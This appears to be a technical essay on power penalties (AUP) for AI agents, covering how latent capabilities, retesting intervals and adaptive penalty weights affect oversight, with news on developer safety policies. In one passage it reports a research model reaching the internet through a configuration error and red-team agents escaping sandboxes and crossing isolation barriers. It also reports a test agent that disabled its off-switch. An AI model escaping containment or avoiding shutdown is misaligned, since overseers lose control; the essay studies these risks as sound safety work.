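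The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports, from the essay, that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.7, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

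So a designer could use a falling loss to decide when to test, but not what to test for. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki also acknowledges that some gains don't show up in the loss, since reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

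Public benchmarks also show different rates of progress over the same period. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to its yearly pace since 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was about 0.5 per cent at the March 2026 launch, 30 per cent in late July and 62.7 per cent in early September. The September score was measured on the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. Someone who tested only in March and September would not have detected any of this rise until September.

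The two results are compatible, because combining many tests can smooth out a jump in one of them. But an option such as the cluster is more like one test than an average, so it could become available suddenly even if the index rises steadily.

### What developers promise about retesting

Anthropic has changed its retesting rules several times. Its original 2023 policy, quoted in the critical post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and another every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

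In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods. The critical post objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a new assessment was due. The same revision dropped a sixfold buffer. Anthropic said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict exactly how much margin a model needed below a dangerous threshold.

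The edition that took effect in July 2026 requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, with no compute trigger or numerical margin. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including serious misalignment and automated research.

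A Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If reports are six months apart, a change just after one of those dates could go unreported for seven months, unless it triggers a separate analysis. A quantity growing at the two rates in the earlier table would increase 3.4-fold or 5.2-fold in that time. The company may run internal tests more often than it publishes reports.

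The old compute trigger had an advantage over the calendar because it shortened the interval automatically when training progress sped up. The 2026 edition gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months. If two years' growth happened in one, it would take 3.8 months. However, the office update would not set off a compute trigger, because it uses no extra training compute.

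In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that better reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It was therefore building automated evaluations to keep up, alongside slower tests by experts. The framework also requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for models that reach Critical, its highest capability level.

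More tests won't help if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks and released to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests. Limited use exposed the gaps in the earlier tests, but only because people noticed what went wrong.

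In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. Under this proposal, developers would have to correct a power penalty before the model gains the new capability. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal also requires developers to predict which abilities a model will have beyond the limit, which Pachocki says they often can't do.

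### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI twice paused some training while it revised its safeguards. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check its safeguards.

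OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting before a test is finished. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. From that day, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. If it had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have spent another 25 days under the earlier safeguards.

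OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a serious problem in another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the models it monitors. Such a system can catch an agent that uses a new option, but it doesn't measure the agent's unused options.

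OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. About three weeks later, training stopped again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

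The second pause therefore produced repairs that the first had not, but it is less clear whether they were sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

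Neither account mentions a power penalty, but the pauses are evidence that a developer can stop frontier training while it revises other safeguards, and that doing so is expensive. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

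### Compare four ways to limit the exposure

A designer can test more often, keep a margin, stop the agent from learning or limit its permissions. The table applies these measures to the office update, assuming the company knows that the update might matter. In this case, stopping learning also means holding back the update, because agents with frozen weights could still use accounts in a new way.

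| Response | Accounts wrongly opened | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test every six months and do nothing else | 1,200 | None beyond the tests |
| Test every month | 450 | Six times as many tests |
| Multiply every measured change by 4.1 | 1,200 | Agents refuse jobs worth 0.5 if their correct penalty is above 0.12 |
| Hold back the update until a test is complete and the penalty is correct | 0 | The whole update arrives 30 days late |
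| Release the update but block new accounts for 30 days | 0 | 300 requests for accounts have to wait |

The margin fails here because it raises the penalty for opening an account only from 0.1 to 0.41. It would work for gains that had grown no more than 4.1-fold since the last test, but the cluster makes the true gain 20 times the modelled one. Applying the same margin everywhere is equivalent to multiplying $\lambda$ by 4.1. (Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically raises separate problems.)

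Stopping gives the most protection, but competition makes it hard to sustain. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 edition commits it to delay highly capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in others. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

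Limiting permissions is less disruptive because the agents can continue their other work. Anthropic took a similar approach to safeguards in general in an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It promised that if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. For the office agents, the difficulty is choosing which permission to limit. Blocking new accounts wouldn't help if the update also let agents run jobs through a shared login.

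Stopping the agents and limiting their permissions also depend on someone suspecting the update early. If nobody does, the company learns of the gain only when the scheduled test detects it on day 104. By then, the agents have opened 1,040 accounts, so an immediate block prevents only the last 160. A log that raises an alert the first time an agent runs a cluster job would allow a much earlier block.

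The best arrangement is probably to use a margin for gradual growth and temporary limits for possible jumps. If the margin is $m$ and it takes $d$ days to test and correct the penalty, the time between tests should be no more than

$$D\log_2 m - d.$$

With a margin of 2 and 30 days for testing and correction, the company can wait at most 59 days between tests if power doubles every 89 days, or about 92 if it doubles every four months. Cutting the 30 days to 10 would let the company wait 20 days longer for the same protection, so automating the recalculation may be cheaper than testing more often.

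The temporary limits should begin whenever a new tool, a larger budget or another such event calls for a retest, and last until the new penalty is in use. They should first cover permissions that could do serious damage on first use.

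## Rescale the penalty as capabilities grow

Temporary limits on permissions give a company time to recompute an agent's auxiliary values. But even with correct values, AUP becomes more lenient as the agent grows stronger, because it divides each gain by what the agent could attain by waiting.

### The same gain costs less

Suppose an action would add 3 to the office agent's auxiliary value. If the auxiliary value of waiting is 10, the penalty for the action is $0.3\lambda$. Once the agent has an account and knows that it can run jobs on the cluster, the value of waiting is 30 and the penalty for the same action falls to $0.1\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the task reward now has to exceed only 0.1 for the agent to take the action, down from 0.3. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 would restore the old penalty.

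Turner and colleagues meant the divisor to cancel changes in the auxiliary rewards' units, but it also cancels a real increase in power.

The penalty also depends on the zero point of the auxiliary reward. Adding 1 per step to that reward doesn't change what the agent can do, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds 100 to every auxiliary value. The penalty for opening an account that gives access to the cluster then falls from 2.0 to $(130-110)/110$, or 0.18.

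Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the penalty for some mild action. Suppose creating a folder adds 1 to the auxiliary value. An action that adds 3 then has a penalty of $3\lambda$ whether waiting is worth 10 or 30, and the zero point no longer matters. If a better harness doubles everything the agent can attain, both gains double and the penalty is still $3\lambda$. The designer has to choose the mild action carefully, because a small error in measuring a near-zero effect causes a large error in every penalty.

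If the divisor stays at 10, the penalty becomes stricter as the agent gets better at ordinary work, although a fixed divisor is simpler. An account that only stores files adds 1, for a penalty of 0.1. For an agent five times as good at everything, the same account would add 5, for a penalty of 0.5, so the agent would stop opening harmless accounts.

### Turner's redesigned penalty

Turner's answer to this weakening was one of four changes to AUP that he proposed in 2020:

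1. Use the agent's own task reward $R$ as the only auxiliary reward. With a separate auxiliary goal, an agent could become much better at its task while its measured power stayed the same, for example by building a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal.
2. Leave out the immediate reward, so that the penalty covers what the agent can attain later and not what it earns now.
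3. Divide by the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much worse it is to wait one step than to take the best action.
4. Penalize only increases. A cautious agent often has to pass up chances to do better at its task, and the designer doesn't want to discourage that.

Let $W(s,a)$ be the expected value of $V^*_R$ in the state that follows action $a$. The agent then maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\{W(s,a)-W(s,\varnothing),\,0\}}{V^*_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

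If doing nothing is already the best action, the divisor is zero and the agent does nothing.

The fourth change penalizes only increases in what the agent can attain. Avoiding shutdown causes such an increase, so the penalty still applies. This avoids the problem with the variant that penalized only decreases, which disabled its off-switch.

The third change keeps the penalty from shrinking. If the best action earns the same immediate reward as waiting, the divisor is $\gamma$ times the numerator, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$, or $1.01\lambda$ at a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty is the same whether the action raises the agent's future value from 100 to 103 or only to 100.03, whereas dividing by the value of waiting would give about $0.03\lambda$ and $0.0003\lambda$. In the earlier example, the penalty for an offer to leave the box 50 steps early was $0.05\lambda$ at a discount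 factor of 0.999. With the agent's task reward in place of the auxiliary reward, the redesigned penalty is about $\lambda$.

An action that brings half the future advantage of the best one receives half the penalty, so the agent is penalized for staying close to its optimal policy. An action that brings only immediate reward receives no penalty. Turner acknowledged that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward it can get in a single step.

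Turner tested the redesign in the small grid with the off-switch. The version of AUP that learns without a world model had disabled the switch at any $\lambda$ up to 1, while the redesigned agent did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. This is encouraging, but the agent can't reach the goal in that grid without disabling the switch, so the test can't show whether the penalty discourages avoiding shutdown or finishing tasks in general. Each step along the best route incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$, so a harmless task with a reward of 1 after eight such steps would also stop being worthwhile at a $\lambda$ of about 0.125. Turner left open whether the redesign would produce the mild behavior he wanted in richer environments.

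### What the redesign does with a missing option

The redesigned penalty ignores power that doesn't help with the agent's own task. If the cluster doesn't help with filing, opening the account adds no penalty, even when the agent's world model is perfect. Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power to pursue its own goal, so it has no motive to collect power that doesn't serve that goal. But the account would still be available if somebody gave the agent a new task or an attacker took control of the agent.

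If the cluster does help with filing, leaving it out of the model distorts the divisor. Suppose waiting leads to a future task value of 10, an ordinary action leads to 10.1, and opening the account leads to 30. In the agent's model, opening the account leads to 10.05. The table leaves out immediate rewards and one step of discounting.

| Action | Penalty as modelled | True penalty |
|---|---|---|
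| Ordinary action | $0.1/0.1$, or $\lambda$ | $0.1/20$, or $0.005\lambda$ |
| Open the account | $0.05/0.1$, or $0.5\lambda$ | $20/20$, or $\lambda$ |

The true values give the account a large penalty and the ordinary action almost none, but the modelled values give the account the smaller penalty, so raising $\lambda$ pushes the agent toward it. The divisor includes the value of the best action, so one missing option can make the penalties for all the other actions too high.

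Armstrong's objection that an agent can evade the penalty by restricting its own future actions also applies after all four changes. Turner later raised a more basic concern about his proposal, which treats a reward function as the agent's goal. He came to regard this as a serious misconception. In his view, reward during training acts more like a learning rate for each example, shaping the network's computations without necessarily giving it the goal of earning reward. If a trained agent pursues something other than $R$, it could gain power that serves its actual aims without getting better at $R$, and the first change would lose its justification. This concern matters less for a planning agent whose program explicitly maximizes $R$.

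### Start strict and lower λ slowly

Turner also proposed a way to choose $\lambda$ without knowing the right value beforehand. The designer starts with a $\lambda$ so large that the agent does nothing, then lowers it slowly and stops as soon as the agent does something useful.

To see why this could work, give each plan a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and an impact $I$, which is its total penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. The agent picks the plan with the highest $u-\lambda I$. Suppose a useful plan has a utility of 0.5 and an impact of 0.1. A catastrophic plan has an impact of 1, and the flawed reward function gives it the maximum utility of 1. The useful plan beats doing nothing once $\lambda$ is below $0.5/0.1=5$. The catastrophic plan beats the useful one only when $\lambda$ is below

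$$\frac{1-0.5}{1-0.1}\approx 0.56.$$

The agent therefore behaves usefully over a ninefold range of $\lambda$, and a designer who halves $\lambda$ each time can't skip over it. Turner requires the measure to penalize catastrophic plans at least, say, ten times as much as the most impactful reasonable plan. The designer then doesn't need to list every plan or have an exact figure for any of them.

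The useful plan also needs enough utility. If its utility were 0.05, it would beat doing nothing only when $\lambda$ was below 0.5, while the catastrophic plan would beat doing nothing whenever $\lambda$ was below 1. As $\lambda$ fell, the agent would switch directly from doing nothing to the catastrophic plan.

The starting value of $\lambda$ matters too, because the condition concerns only the ratio between impacts. Halving every measured impact would double the thresholds to 10 and 1.1, so a designer who started at $\lambda=1$ would get the catastrophe immediately. Turner suggested setting the first level by the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip, and relaxing the penalty in steps of that size. Starting this slowly adds training time, which he listed among the reasons that competing developers might cut corners.

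### Why latent power breaks the tenfold condition

Suppose an ordinary filing plan has an impact of 0.2 and the plan to open the account has a true impact of 2.0. The second impact is exactly ten times the first, so the condition holds. But in the agent's model, opening the account has an impact of 0.1. Both plans have a utility of 0.5.

| Plan | Beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below, as measured | With true impacts |
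|---|---|---|
| File reports | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Open the account | 5 | 0.25 |

As the designer lowers $\lambda$, the agent opens the account before it files any reports. The designer would probably take this for the first sign of useful work and stop lowering $\lambda$. Lowering it more slowly wouldn't help, because the plans would appear in the same order.

A larger safety factor would help only if the designer knew how much the measure might miss. Here it captures a twentieth of the true impact, so a catastrophic plan would need 200 times the true impact of a reasonable one to look ten times as impactful.

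The argument also assumes a fixed set of plans. A software update that adds options can make a catastrophic plan possible at a $\lambda$ that was previously safe, so the designer would have to return $\lambda$ to a strict setting after each such change.

### Adjust λ after every observed loss

A different approach is to let outcomes set $\lambda$. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, studied a rule that makes an agent more cautious after a bad outcome and slightly less cautious after a good one. If a larger $\lambda$ means more caution, the rule is

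$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The *loss* $\ell_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome of step $t$ was. The target $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and the step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes.

The rule keeps the long-run average loss at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. This guarantee requires the agent to be *eventually safe*. There must be some level of $\lambda$ such that, if $\lambda$ stays at or above it for a set number of steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target.

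In one of their tests, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians recorded on video. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 meters or more, a target meant to prevent collisions. With step sizes from 100 to 1,000, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With a step size of 50, it hit somebody even though its average distance was 3.3 meters, which met the target.

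Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the rule to a penalty modeled on AUP. In their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, several overseers score each action the agent is considering. An overseer can be a small language model, a safety check or an auxiliary Q-value. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a safe default such as doing nothing, the penalty is

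$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. There is no scaling term, because the rule adjusts $\lambda$ instead.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level at which the agent always takes the default. Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ steps,

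$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

The proof sums the updates to $\lambda$, which shows that the total loss above target equals the total change in $\lambda$ divided by $\eta$. $\lambda$ can't rise more than one step past $\bar\lambda$, because above $\bar\lambda$ the agent takes the default and has no losses, so $\lambda$ falls. With $\lambda_0=1$, $\bar\lambda=3$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the average loss is at most 26 per cent after 100 steps and 7.1 per cent after 1,000.

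The guarantee requires a default that is always available and never causes a loss. Every other action must have a penalty above zero, and somebody has to observe the exact loss after each step. A delay of up to $D$ steps adds only $D/n$ to the bound. Random errors that average out to zero add an amount that shrinks over time, but the amount added by a consistent error may never shrink.

Latent power can violate the last two assumptions. If the overseers give opening an account the same score as waiting, its penalty is zero and no $\lambda$ is large enough to prevent it. If they notice only a small difference, the necessary $\lambda$ may be very large. Overman and Bayati show that $\lambda=B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent every loss, where $B$ is the largest advantage in $U$ that any action has over the default and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on a harmful action. With $B=0.5$, this gives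 $\lambda=0.25$ if the penalty on opening the account is its true value of 2.0, and $\lambda=5$ if the penalty is 0.1.

If nobody notices that the agent has gained access to a cluster, the recorded loss is zero. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each step without a recorded loss lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005, so 200 such steps lower it by 1, and the penalty gets weaker while the agent collects accounts.

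### Results in text games and a changing grid

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations the agent could have avoided. They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero.

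| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0 per cent | 35.0 | 0 per cent | 250.0 |
| Target of 5 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 39.5 | 6.1 per cent | 316.2 |
| Target of 10 per cent | 10.9 per cent | 49.0 | 8.2 per cent | 332.2 |
| Target of 15 per cent | 12.7 per cent | 55.5 | 12.0 per cent | 343.3 |
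| No penalty | 21.5 per cent | 54.0 | 30.0 per cent | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, though slightly too high for the 5 per cent target, probably because 100 steps were too few for the early losses to average out. A target of 15 per cent did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the violations, so the rates include only those it recognized. The controller received those labels at every step, whereas a new permission might go unnoticed for weeks.

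Overman and Bayati also compared the online rule with a fixed $\lambda$, in a grid where an agent could harm wildlife that was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The rates of harm were nearly equal, at about 23 per cent of steps, but the online rule earned a reward of 70 and the fixed penalty earned 62. The rate of harm also varied much less between runs under the online rule. But the seasons changed gradually and repeated every 50 steps, which suits a rule that learns from repeated losses. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

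### One sudden jump under four schedules

When the value of waiting triples, $\lambda$ has to rise from 1 to 3 to restore the old penalty on a gain of 3. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each full loss adds 0.095, so this takes at least 22 observed losses. Steps without a loss lower $\lambda$, and at one loss in every 20 steps it doesn't rise at all. Overman and Bayati construct a case in which the agent causes a loss at every step until $\lambda$ is high enough, so a tighter proof couldn't remove the delay.

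With a step size of 2.2, a single loss would raise $\lambda$ above 3. The increase would come only after that loss, and 19 quiet steps would bring $\lambda$ back to 1.

The table applies four schedules to the software update that lets new accounts run jobs on the cluster. In the third, the designer lowered $\lambda$ to 2 before the update, while the other three start with $\lambda$ at 1. The penalties are calculated from the formulas because nobody appears to have run this comparison.

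| Schedule | New account, before the company recomputes the values | New account, afterwards | Later gain of 3, for an agent that has the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Renormalized, with the divisor kept at 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gradually lowered $\lambda$ | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Online $\lambda$ | 0.1, plus about 0.01 for each observed loss | 2.0 if $\lambda$ is still 1 | 0.1, rising to 0.3 after 22 losses |

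An account is worth 0.5 in task reward, so an agent opens the first one under all four schedules. Once the company recomputes the values, an agent without an account declines to open one under all four. The length of the recalibration interval matters more for that decision than the schedule does. The schedules differ mainly in how they treat agents that already have the cluster. Renormalizing works best for those agents because it keeps the old penalty without waiting for losses.

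The online rule can prevent most of these losses sooner than monthly tests can. Suppose all the company's agents share one $\lambda$, each offer of an account counts as a step, and staff immediately record each new account as a loss. At ten offers a day, $\lambda$ passes 5 after 43 accounts, in less than five days, and the agents start to decline. With monthly tests alone, the company would need about 45 days to correct the penalty (15 until the next test begins and 30 to finish it and apply the result), and the agents would wrongly open 450 accounts. But at that $\lambda$ the agents would also refuse much of their harmless work, and they would still open about one account in every 20 offers, or one every two days. Staff who can already tell that an account is a loss would do better to correct its penalty to 2.0 directly.

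The online rule therefore suits harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as an agent sending too many emails. Designers who use it should set a minimum for $\lambda$, so that a quiet period can't shrink the penalty toward zero. The minimum doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can only make the agent more cautious.

The designer can renormalize the power penalty at every retest by choosing a few familiar actions, measuring the penalty on each, and adjusting the divisor or $\lambda$ until the penalties match their earlier values. The designer should leave out any action whose effects the update may have changed. If opening an account were one of the familiar actions, its penalty would have risen from 0.1 to 2.0, and the adjustment would divide every penalty by 20.
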